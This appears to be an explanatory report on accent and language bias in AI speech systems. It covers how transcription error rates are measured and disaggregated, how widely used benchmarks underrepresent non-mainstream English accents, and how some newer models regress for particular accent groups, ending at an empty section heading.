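# Accents, languages and the safety testing of AI speech systems

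## Speech systems, accents and what safety testing covers

AI speech systems take in a human voice and transcribe it, translate it, rate the speaker or hold a conversation. The oldest kind, automatic speech recognition (ASR), turns recorded speech into text. It runs in phones, customer-service lines, medical transcription tools and court reporting software, as Liang notes in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026). Newer systems also reply to the speaker. The tests that developers report lean towards English, and within English towards Mainstream US English, the prestige American variety. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues argue in *Connecting the Dots* (2026) that the standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test material for comparing systems) work as an unwritten language policy favouring this variety. People who speak other languages, or English with another accent, often get a system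 that works worse for them, and the developer may not know how much worse.

Many people are affected. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, and 63 percent of them speak to it directly, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

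Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* claims support for more than 85 languages, including regional accents and dialects, with an average word error rate (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong) of 2.6 percent on recordings. A speaker from Lagos or Glasgow can't tell from that average how accurately the software will transcribe them. Speaking is harder to cover than listening. The live translator in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) accepts more than 70 languages but produces 13. OpenAI also warns that its GPT‑Live voice models may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages.

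Some recent news about accents concerns the voices AI systems speak with. *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 regional voices. *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they cover seven language variants, with more than ten voices for UK English alone. Giving a system a Scottish voice does not by itself improve its ability to understand Scottish speakers.

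### Two ways to build a system that listens

In the older design, called a cascade, a transcriber turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a voice generator reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI now describes it as slow and stilted, with information lost between the models.

The newer design is the audio language model, a large language model that takes speech as direct input, without a transcript. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, for instance, used one model to take in and produce audio. Products also mix the designs. *FireRedChat* (2025), a voice system with interchangeable parts, has a version in which an audio language model interprets speech and composes the reply, and a separate generator turns the reply into audio. GPT‑Live processes and produces speech at the same time, but passes harder questions to another model in the background.

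In a chain, the language model receives only the transcript, not the speaker's pronunciation. If the transcriber gets the words right, the model receives the same sentence whether a Texan or a Ghanaian spoke it, so it can't treat them differently because of how they sound. Distinctive words and grammar can still reach the model, unless the transcriber standardizes them. However, the model can't check the transcript against the recording. In an example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), a question mentioned a "mountie" at a subway, but the transcriber wrote "Amante". Without the Canadian clue, the system answered New York instead of Toronto.

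A transcript also omits stress and tone, which can change a sentence's meaning. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) used a transcript-based chain as a baseline. It performed about as well as some audio models overall, and was clearly worse only on questions that depended on stress or tone.

An audio language model keeps the whole signal, including the accent, so it can also fail by getting every word right but giving some speakers worse answers. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues tested for this in *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) by using cloned voices to ask the same questions in six English accents. Two of their three models transcribed all the accents about equally well, but human raters found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful than the answers to Mainstream US English. This evidence is only suggestive, because an automated judge scoring each answer separately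 found no significant overall effect of accent, the human ratings were pooled across all three models, including the one that transcribed erratically, and each accent was based on two source speakers. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing, so asking a model to identify an accent is a poor way to check whether the accent affects its answers.

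It would be natural to conclude that chains mishear people and audio models discriminate against them. Billa's results make that too neat. Billa defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where Y is the right answer, I(A; Y) is the information that the audio carries about it, and I(T; Y) is the information that the transcript carries. For sorting news stories by topic the surplus is close to zero, since the words are enough. For spotting sarcasm it should be larger. Billa's prediction was that where the surplus is near zero, an audio model should behave just like a chain built on the same language model, down to making the same mistakes.

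One model, Ultravox, behaved much like its matching chain. On news topics their answers agreed at 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Both made the "mountie" error. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio diverged much more from its chain. Billa also found something like a written transcript forming in the intermediate layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and showed that they needed it to do the tasks. The models tested are old by late 2026 (the one closed system was Gemini 2.0 Flash), so newer models may resemble their chains more or less closely. But an audio model can plausibly have both problems, mishearing accented speech on factual questions and responding to the accent itself on open-ended ones.

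Neither design is clearly better overall. *AzeroS* (2026) reports that most audio models still trailed chains on VoiceBench, a benchmark of spoken requests, but did better on AIR-Bench, where emotion and speaking style count. A safety test therefore has to cover both kinds of failure.

### Accent, dialect and language

An accent is the way people from a particular region, social group or first-language background pronounce a language. It includes rhythm and melody as well as vowels and consonants. Dialects also differ in words and grammar. Markl and Lai (2023) point out in *Everyone has an accent* that many people speak the standard dialect with a regional accent.

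Everyone has an accent, as Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) point out in *Speaking of accent*. Received Pronunciation, the accent of the British upper class, is as much an accent as Liverpool's Scouse. People who say someone has no accent usually mean that the person speaks the variety they consider normal. Prinos, Patwari and Power add that listeners, including the human transcribers whose work ASR is meant to replace, understand familiar accents more easily. They read 22 research papers from 2022 that dealt with ASR and accent or dialect. None defined "accent" or "dialect", and more than a quarter treated an accent as something that some people don't have.

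The labels "non-native" and "non-standard" are especially easy to confuse. "Non-native" means that a person learned the language after another one, while "non-standard" describes the social position of a variety that differs from the one schools and broadcasters treat as correct. English is an official language in Nigeria, and many Nigerians grow up speaking it, so their English may be non-standard by American or British norms without being foreign to them. The same applies to a Glaswegian. A Dutch person with a BBC accent, however, is a non-native speaker of a standard variety.

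Researchers fairly often mix up native and non-native accents. Markl and Lai describe a study whose raters could label a speaker "native" (such as US, UK or Australian), "non-native" (such as Korean, Japanese or Philippine), or Indian, with four grades up to "very thick". The accented-English portion of *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) groups Scottish and Singaporean speakers with Japanese and Chinese ones. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a single average over its six accents would hide which kind of accent the software handles poorly.

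First-language background is a more precise label, because the sounds of a first language affect how people pronounce later ones. It is still coarse, because speakers who share a first language vary widely, as Markl and Lai stress. A national label such as "Indian English" covers people with many first languages.

A low-resource language has little recorded and transcribed speech available for building systems, even if it has many speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online. Building speech systems takes more than web text, because people also have to transcribe recordings. The endangered languages that Liang studied have no large transcribed collections, no standard spelling and no benchmarks,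 and transcribing an hour of fieldwork audio can take fifty or more hours of expert labour.

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence, as many bilingual people routinely do. Google's *Audio transcription* guide states that its model handles both kinds of mixing without any setup. Liang instead uses the term for speakers dropping their own dialect so that the system will recognize their speech.

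### What counts as safety

In safety testing, developers mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a current example. OpenAI tested the models on real audio from users who had agreed to share it, and on synthetic speech written to test hard cases under its policies. Testers working in multiple languages also tried to get the models to impersonate people or identify a speaker by voice. OpenAI discusses the results by category of harm but doesn't break them down by accent or language, so a reader can't tell from the card whether the models refuse harmful requests as reliably for a caller from Manila as for one from Ohio.

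*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) found multilingual safety results for only 8 percent of the speech models it surveyed. It uses a broader notion of safety that includes fairness, but for accents the notion has to be broader still. Besides refusing harmful requests, a safe system treats speakers fairly, whether it is scoring a job interview or giving advice, and avoids dangerous errors in use. The protective tools around it also have to work for everyone. A cloned-voice detector that flags real customers as fakes because of their accent is a safety problem, even though no chatbot has said anything harmful.

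Transcription accuracy is different from safety. A system can transcribe a request for a weapon perfectly and then help with it, or mishear a shopping list without harming anyone. The two are hard to separate when a model gives a harmless answer only because it misunderstood a harmful request, which Savoldi and colleagues call "safe by accident". GPT‑realtime‑2, the OpenAI model with the lowest unsafe rate in their test, did this in 9.9 percent of its responses. If a model mishears one accent more than others, a test that counts only harmful answers could rate it as safer for speakers with that accent, and better speech recognition would then make the score worse.

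Accuracy failures become safety failures when someone acts on the wrong words and the speaker has little chance to catch the mistake. A person dictating a text message can see an error on the screen, but a patient doesn't usually see the dose that the software wrote into the clinical note. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) names healthcare, job interviews and court reporting as settings where inaccurate transcripts can cause direct harm. Small errors also matter if they repeatedly affect the same people, because a slightly worse transcript at every interview is a fairness failure even when no single mistake is serious. Mishearing can also cause a safeguard to fail. GPT‑Live can offer a crisis helpline in conversations about self-harm, but this helps only if the system understands what the person said.

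### Four claims

The case for testing speech systems on more voices depends on four claims:

1. The tests leave many speakers out.
2. Systems work worse for those speakers.
3. The failures cause harm.
4. Better-designed data can help.

People tend to confuse these claims, but they need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false. For example, a speech system might work well for a group that is missing from every benchmark.

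Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for prominent ASR systems and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of accent diversity. They compare benchmarks to the routine checks that programmers run to make sure an update hasn't broken anything. On this view, leaving accents out of the tests allows a gap in performance between accents to grow unnoticed, though it doesn't create the gap.

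The evidence on whether speech systems work worse for some speakers is mixed. Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets and found sizeable average gaps in all eight, with statistically significant narrowing over time in only two. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, found substantial variation across 14 English accents in role-played service calls. By contrast, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that two audio models were each about equally accurate on every accent. Their test speech came from voice-cloning software, though, and a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's older transcriber, also did equally well on all the accents. This suggests that cloning may have softened the accents, so recordings of real people should probably carry more weight.

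Harm is the hardest to establish because error rates don't measure the effects of errors, so it takes evidence from the people affected. Liang surveyed speakers from four US dialect communities, who reported over-pronouncing their words, blaming themselves and, in some cases, giving up on the technology. These self-reports are better evidence of frustration and effort than of consequences such as a wrong prescription.

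The claim about data covers both test sets that expose a gap and training data that narrows it. Beck and colleagues commissioned new recordings for their benchmark to reduce the chance that systems had trained on the answers. For training, Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already have targeted remedies, but they see no guarantee that developers will use them in the next generation of models. A method that works in a research paper may therefore not help the people who use the products.

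## How transcription errors are counted and how averages hide groups

Most evidence that speech systems work worse for some speakers comes from comparing the software's transcript with one that a person has checked, called the reference. The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions) and N is the number of words in the reference. A scoring program aligns the software's transcript with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, then counts those corrections.

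Suppose a doctor says "take one pill in the morning" and the software writes "take nine pills in the morning". The software has substituted two of the six words, "nine" for "one" and "pills" for "pill", so the WER is 33 percent.

WER can exceed 100 percent because there is no limit on insertions. If a caller says "yes" and the software writes "yes I think so", it has made three insertions for one spoken word, a WER of 300 percent. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) recorded a WER of 295.9 percent for one OpenAI transcriber on Gujarati, which they attributed to failed language detection and invented text.

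WER also gives every word the same weight. In the pill example, "nine" could poison the patient and "pills" is harmless, but each error adds 17 points. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how much this matters. Two clinicians read 298 mistranscribed patient utterances and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER correlated poorly with their judgments. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" counts as only one substitution. Newer scores that compare meaning also correlated poorly. The clinicians agreed with each other on just 79 percent of cases, so even experts find severity hard to judge.

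Some measures count only the errors that researchers worry about. One, in *Beyond WER* (2026), is the share of medical conversations in which a negation flips, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) scores only medical terms, but warns that even this may not reflect clinical impact. Even so, WER remains the usual measure for comparing accents.

### How an average hides a group

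Test scores usually pool the errors of all speakers and divide by all the words, so a group counts in proportion to how much of the test it supplies. Suppose 95 percent of the words come from mainstream speakers, with a WER of 5 percent, and 5 percent come from other speakers, with a WER of 30 percent. The average is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25 percent.

The next version scores 4 percent for the mainstream speakers and 45 percent for the others:

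0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 45 = 6.05 percent.

The average has improved, but the system now gets almost half of the smaller group's words wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would release the new version.

Giving each group equal weight would expose the problem here, since the average would rise from 17.5 to 24.5 percent. But an equally weighted average can still hide a group that doesn't improve. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch recognizer on native adults and tested it on five other groups. They then added sped-up and slowed-down copies of the training recordings. On read speech, the equally weighted average fell from 40.0 to 38.6 percent. Native children improved most, from 41.6 to 35.1 percent, while non-native adults, who had the highest error rate, went from 57.2 to 58.5 percent, a small rise that could be noise.

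### Gaps, ratios and the worst-served group

The obvious remedy is to publish a disaggregated result, with a separate score for each group. Three summary measures then make the differences easier to compare:

- The absolute gap is the worst group's WER minus the best group's, in percentage points.
- The ratio is the worst group's WER divided by the best group's, so 1 means equal performance.
- Worst-group error is simply the WER of the group with the most errors.

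The absolute gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine systems on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands from US speakers, in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026). The table shows two of these systems alongside the invented example. In both systems, White speakers had the lowest WER of seven ethnic groups and Black speakers had the highest.

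| System | Best group's WER | Worst group's WER | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented version 1 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 25.0 points | 6.0 |
| Invented version 2 | 4.0% | 45.0% | 41.0 points | 11.3 |
| Wav2Vec2 (older) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (newer) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The absolute gap in error rate between Black and White speakers is nearly two-thirds smaller with Qwen3 than with Wav2Vec2, but the ratio is almost twice as high. Black speakers get far fewer errors with Qwen3, but still three times as many as White speakers. Wav2Vec2 would look fairer on the ratio alone, even though it performs badly for everyone, a pattern Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". They recommend publishing each group's WER alongside a relative measure. Worst-group error is probably more informative than the gap or the ratio for deciding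 whether a system is fit to use, because it measures the errors that the worst-served speakers encounter.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the comparison group. Patel and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper on five groups of people talking to a machine. WER was on average 18.85 points higher for the other groups than for the best-served group. The average difference was only 1.58 points when the comparison was with standard adult speakers, because Whisper also did badly on those adults, whose recordings were telephone conversations, which are hard to transcribe. Patel and colleagues recommend using the best-served group as the reference when a model's training data isn't available.

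The ratio becomes unreliable when there are many small groups, because it is calculated from the two most extreme scores and chance alone will produce some extremes. Ginjala and colleagues found a ratio of about 15 for one version of Whisper across 21 first languages, some with as few as 50 recordings.

An average over several badly served groups is steadier than the score for the worst one alone. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, reported the score for the single worst language. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems partly on the average of their 15 worst languages and on how widely scores varied between languages. Scores were character error rates, which apply the WER formula to letters. The best baseline system averaged 40.2 percent over all languages but 82.5 percent over its worst 15. The best competition entries cut the overall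 average by about 19 points and the worst-15 average by only about 4.

The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) points out that no single number can show whether a system is fair, because different definitions of fairness can conflict.

### When a gap may not come from the accent

A group of ten speakers may happen to include two who mumble. Recording the same ten people for longer won't fix this, because the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

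n > 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in the same group. The z values set the allowed rates of false alarms and missed gaps. With common settings (z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84), a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, the test needs about 35 speakers per group. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many, about 140. Herron and colleagues also advise averaging each speaker's scores first, so that one talkative person doesn't dominate the group's result.

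Treating every recording as independent evidence produces false alarms. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups with the same true WER, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings. When speakers varied a lot, the usual comparison found a statistically significant gap in 42.6 percent of runs, instead of the intended 5 percent. On real audiobook recordings, the same comparison found that men had significantly fewer errors than women on one test set and significantly more on another. The sets had only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant once the analysis allowed for variation between speakers.

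Accent results need the same caution. Ginjala and colleagues tested Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on 51 recordings of African-accented English and found a WER of 8.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 4.8 to 12.4). They calculated the interval by resampling recordings, not speakers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Groups can also differ in things other than accent. One may have noisier recordings, harder topics or older speakers. Liu and colleagues handle this with a mixed-effects Poisson regression, a statistical model of error counts. In words, it is

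log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors.

The main result is the group effect, which gives the ratio between two groups' WERs when everything else in the model is equal. The speaker effect accounts for some people being easier or harder to recognize than their group as a whole, which helps keep one person's habits from being counted as an effect of accent. The other factors can include recording quality, age and a numerical summary of what the person said, which stands in for topic and wording. For example, the model uses all the recordings to estimate how far noise raises the error rate, and adjusts the group comparison for it.

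In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave one group far more recordings with a feature that raised errors by about 11 percent. The simple comparison wrongly showed a significant gap between the groups in 83.3 percent of runs, and the regression did so in 5.1 percent. But if all the Scottish recordings came from cars and all the American ones from studios, no regression could separate accent from noise. Regression also can't adjust for a trait that is missing from the data.

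Raw gaps between groups can be misleading, as they were in the Fair-Speech dataset. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the dataset, already used this kind of regression. In the raw scores, men had about twice the WER of women, and some non-native speakers did better than native ones. Herron and colleagues reanalysed the data with three recognizers, comparing groups that matched on every recorded trait except one. The gaps by gender and age disappeared, but the higher error rate for Black speakers remained. It also explained why native speakers had scored worse than some non-native ones, because among native speakers only Black speakers were recognized worse.

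Ginjala and colleagues also found more transcription errors for men on Fair-Speech, but suggested that the cause was how men's voices sound. An uneven mix of speakers is the more likely explanation, given the matched comparison by Herron and colleagues, though they tested mostly older systems.

Adjusting for other factors isn't always right, either. Herron and colleagues note that speakers of low socioeconomic status in Fair-Speech were more likely to have noisy recordings. If that is also true in daily life, removing the effect of noise helps identify the cause of a gap but understates how badly the system works for those people. Reporting both the raw and adjusted gaps therefore makes sense.

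### Languages with several correct spellings

WER is calculated as if the reference were the only correct way to write what someone said. In English, simple rules handle most cases where there is more than one correct way, such as treating "six" and "6" as the same word. But many Indian languages have flexible spelling, optional marks, and compounds that people write as one word or two. In a Hindi example from Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), a transcriber wrote the English word "doctor" in Latin letters and the software wrote it in Hindi script. Both are acceptable, but WER counts one error in five words, or 20 percent.

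In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recognizer's output in 22 languages, leaving valid spellings alone. They then compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts. The two human-approved versions differed by 20.4 percent WER on average. Some of the difference came from human mistakes and unclear audio, but spelling was a main cause.

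Their alternative, orthographically informed WER, replaces the single reference with a list of acceptable forms for each word or phrase. An English sentence might have one list with "coloured" and "colored" and another with "catalogue" and "catalog". The scoring program tries the possible combinations and counts errors against the one closest to the software's output. A language model proposes the variants and native speakers correct them. This took 1.2 minutes per recording, compared with 2.4 minutes for a fresh transcript. *Vimarsha* (2026), another benchmark covering 22 Indian languages, uses the same measure.

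The change also affects comparisons between languages and between systems. One recognizer that Bhogale and colleagues tested had a WER of 30.1 percent on Malayalam and 14.6 percent on Gujarati, a gap of 15.5 points. With acceptable spellings allowed, the scores were 16.0 and 9.7 percent, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the scoring. On Tamil, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 17.4 points higher than that recognizer's under plain WER, but only 4.3 points higher under the new measure.

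Using variant lists doesn't remove every false error. The scores were still 6.9 points higher, on average, than those based on the transcribers' corrections, which Bhogale and colleagues attribute to ambiguous audio. However, the corrections may miss some real errors, since a person editing a draft can let a plausible mistake stand. A variant list that is too permissive would also hide real errors.

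### Counting sounds instead of words

Phoneme error rate also avoids relying on spelling. It uses the same formula as WER but counts phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words in a language. It suits systems that write speech in a phonetic alphabet, including those for languages without a standard spelling.

A correct reference is hard to get because expert phonetic transcription is expensive. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) therefore used software to convert written transcripts into phonemes. The conversion tends to produce the standard pronunciation, whatever the speaker said. If someone pronounces "this" with a "d" and the system correctly writes a "d", that can be scored as an error.

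Saha and colleagues therefore tried a "soft" version that doesn't penalize substitutions between similar sounds. Its mapping gave priority to English when languages conflicted. For one system, the error rate on Spanish fell from 33.3 to 10.4 percent, while the rates for Hindi, Tamil and several other languages didn't change. Across both systems, the average error rate for lower-resource languages was 36 percent above that of English, Spanish and French with the original score, and about 101 percent above it with the soft score. The soft score can also be too lenient, because it treats "t" and "d" as interchangeable in English and so doesn't count transcribing "down" as "town" as an error.

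On US voice commands, phoneme error rates were higher for non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia than for speakers from nearly every US region. The soft score reduced the differences, but the pattern remained. It may reflect real recognition errors. It may also come from the references, because a system that transcribed an accent faithfully could score worse against them than one that replaced it with the standard pronunciation.

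## Which accents of English the standard benchmarks include

Developers who release a speech recognizer usually publish its error rates on a few well-known test sets. Metzger and colleagues reviewed the reports for 16 systems from ten model families, released between 2021 and 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. Of the 61 evaluations in these reports, 12 used a test set whose creators describe it as including a range of accents. Of the 24 distinct test sets, 7 fit that description. Four families had no such test: Microsoft's WavLM, and Meta's MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual. Every report included mainstream US English.

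Some of these counts are debatable. Metzger and colleagues leave out CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers that OpenAI used to test Whisper. Including it would make the total 13. For Google's Chirp 3, released in 2025, they rely on a 2023 paper about an earlier Google model, so they may have missed later tests.

Published reports also don't show everything that a developer measures. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives results for an internal test set with 16 accents of English, but only as one average. Alibaba can use such a test to check whether an update has made recognition less accurate for Indian speakers, for example, but people outside the company can't.

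In another respect the count is generous, because a benchmark can use a test set with many accents without reporting a result for each. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that compared 86 systems as of March 2026. Its main English ranking uses eight test sets, including three of the seven that Metzger and colleagues count as covering accents, but it orders the systems by their average over all eight. CORAAL appears only in a separate ranking for long recordings.

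In May 2026 Hugging Face added private recordings of Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American speakers to its Open ASR Leaderboard. According to *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the default average excludes these recordings, and the site shows one score for American accents and one for all the others combined. Hugging Face withholds the separate scores so that developers can't tune their systems to a particular accent. That is a reasonable worry, but in the combined score a good result on British speech can make up for a bad one on Indian speech.

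Metzger and colleagues take the idea that benchmarks act as an unwritten language policy from *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022). No publisher, regulator or professional body tells developers which test sets to use, but seven of the ten families used FLEURS and six used LibriSpeech. These habits determine which kinds of English a system has to handle well before its developers consider it good enough. The argument is about effects, so it doesn't depend on anyone intending to exclude Scottish or Nigerian speakers.

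### How the benchmarks got their speakers

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read books aloud. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, LibriSpeech's makers transcribed every speaker with a recognizer trained on readings from the Wall Street Journal, ranked the speakers by error rate, and labelled the half with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other". The stated aim for the clean training recordings was better sound quality and "accents closer to US English".

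The best-known LibriSpeech score comes from the clean test set, whose speakers were included because an earlier recognizer transcribed them well. A low error rate on that set is therefore weak evidence of how well a system transcribes the people the earlier recognizer transcribed badly. The nine systems that Ginjala and colleagues tested had error rates of 1.5 to 3.5 percent on the clean set and 7.7 to 22.7 percent on the English part of Common Voice.

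*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a much bigger difference. Two strong models, Whisper Large and Conformer Large, get 2 to 3 percent of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean set and about 38 percent wrong on the Nepali speakers. No American group read the same material, so some of the difference may come from the recordings or the text.

*FLEURS* covers 102 languages. To build it, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) took 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia, already translated into the other 101 languages, and collected recordings of each sentence from three native speakers per language. They aimed for a minimum share of each sex but describe no such target for accents. Their language list describes English as "American English", and Metzger and colleagues also heard American English when they inspected the recordings. A developer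 who tests on all 102 languages therefore tests only one main variety of English.

Anyone can contribute to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech. Volunteers read sentences from a screen, and other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches its text. According to *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019), a recording enters the official collection if it gets two votes in favour before it gets two against. Stating an accent is optional. By 2019 nearly 40,000 people had contributed in English. Nobody recruited them by accent, so the mix of accents depends on who took part. Two later audits cited by Metzger and colleagues found that Mainstream US English was by far the most common accent. The voting may narrow the range of accents further, since listeners could reject a correct reading in an accent they aren't used to.

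Common Voice expands by adding languages. Volunteers translate the website, collect at least 5,000 sentences and start recording. This helps speakers of Welsh or Tatar, but it adds no new accents of English and can make results for the existing ones harder to see. The MMS paper, for example, reports results over the whole of Common Voice, where less common English accents are a small part of one language among many.

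Adding hours of speech has the same limitation. Metzger and colleagues trace the emphasis on size to the slogan "there is no data like more data", attributed to Robert Mercer of IBM. LibriSpeech and similar collections were advertised by their hours, with little information about who was speaking. Twice as many audiobooks from the same kinds of volunteers would mostly give developers more of the accents they already had.

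Extending a model to more languages can also make it less accurate on the standard English tests while improving its average over many accents. Srivastav and colleagues report that the error rate of NVIDIA's Parakeet on the leaderboard rose from 6.05 to 6.32 percent when the company extended it from English to 25 languages. But on the call-centre recordings that Beck and colleagues made with speakers of 14 accents, the 25-language version did slightly better than the English-only one with four of the five methods they tried for splitting the audio.

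### Sixteen systems on eight datasets

If the gaps were shrinking anyway, the choice of benchmarks would matter less. To find out, Metzger and colleagues tested the 16 systems on recordings that none of the development teams had used for evaluation. They began with 39 collections and kept four that had accent labels, native speakers for comparison and intelligible audio:

- **Speech Accent Archive:** people with 12 first languages read the same short paragraph.
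- **L2-Arctic:** 24 non-native speakers with six first languages read sentences aloud. In a separate dataset, 22 of them describe a picture story in their own words.
- **OpenSLR83:** volunteers from six regions of the UK and Ireland read sentences.
- **ALLSTAR:** students from 22 language backgrounds read from *The Little Prince*, the Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences written for hearing tests. Each text counts as a dataset.

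In each of the eight datasets, Metzger and colleagues picked the accent with the highest average error rate across the systems and compared it with a standard accent. The standard was Mainstream US English, except in OpenSLR83, where it was Standard Southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English in OpenSLR83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English in the *Little Prince* readings.

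They then calculated the Spearman correlation (ρ) between the order of release and the size of the gap. A value of −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release, and a value of 0 would mean that there was no trend. Only OpenSLR83 (ρ = −0.75) and the L2-Arctic readings (ρ = −0.60) showed a statistically significant decline, and neither gap has closed. Even the best system on L2-Arctic's Vietnamese English, one of Alibaba's, had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap widened again over the most recent releases and returned to its average of 9.2 points with Omnilingual, the newest system.

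For the other six results, the test could easily have missed a moderate decline, because with 16 systems a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to reach significance. The results do make a fast, steady decline unlikely.

### Measuring the setbacks

The gaps moved up and down because later systems were often worse than earlier ones. Metzger and colleagues measure these setbacks with a score called Mean Degradation (MD). For an earlier system mⱼ and a later system mᵢ, the change in word error rate is

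d(mⱼ → mᵢ) = WER(mᵢ) − WER(mⱼ).

MD is the average of these changes over every pair in which the later system is worse:

MD = average of all d(mⱼ → mᵢ) where j < i and d > 0.

Suppose three successive systems have error rates of 20, 10 and 25 percent for an accent. The third is 5 points worse than the first and 15 points worse than the second, so MD is 10 points. The improvement from 20 to 10 percent doesn't enter the calculation.

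| Dataset | Standard accent | MD | Comparison accent | MD | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | US | 3.9 | Vietnamese | 11.4 | Yes |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | US | 7.5 | Korean | 9.8 | Yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | US | 11.6 | Korean | 11.7 | No |
| OpenSLR83 | Southern British | 8.4 | Irish | 16.5 | No |
| ALLSTAR, *Little Prince* | US | 2.5 | Vietnamese | 3.6 | Yes |
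| ALLSTAR, Human Rights | US | 1.2 | Cantonese | 3.8 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test 1 | US | 2.3 | Nkore | 11.8 | Yes |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test 2 | US | 2.7 | Nkore | 14.1 | Yes |

The comparison accent had the higher score in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. In the Speech Accent Archive the scores were nearly equal because the first version of Whisper did unusually badly on American speakers. The change was smaller for Korean speakers because earlier systems had already done badly on them. The difference in OpenSLR83 looks large, but the Irish sample had only 50 recordings, all of men, while each of the other accents had 100, balanced by sex.

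The largest setback between Whisper Large v2 (December 2022) and MMS (May 2023) was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, on the second list of hearing-test sentences. On the first list, the setback was 45 points. MMS tended to write down sounds instead of words. Whisper correctly transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's sentence beginning "without a doubt", but MMS began it "wit dou a doubt".

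The 65-point figure comes from comparing two companies' models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, not two versions of one product. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages. People who kept using Whisper noticed no change, but a company that switched to MMS for its language coverage could have made its service almost useless to Nkore speakers.

Canary-Qwen, an NVIDIA model, is a less dramatic but more worrying example, because it was built for high accuracy in English. It ranked near the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an average error rate of about 5 percent. On some of the accented speech in ALLSTAR, it did worse than older versions of Whisper, by 6.7 points in one comparison and 10.1 in another. It transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

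### Why a setback can go unnoticed

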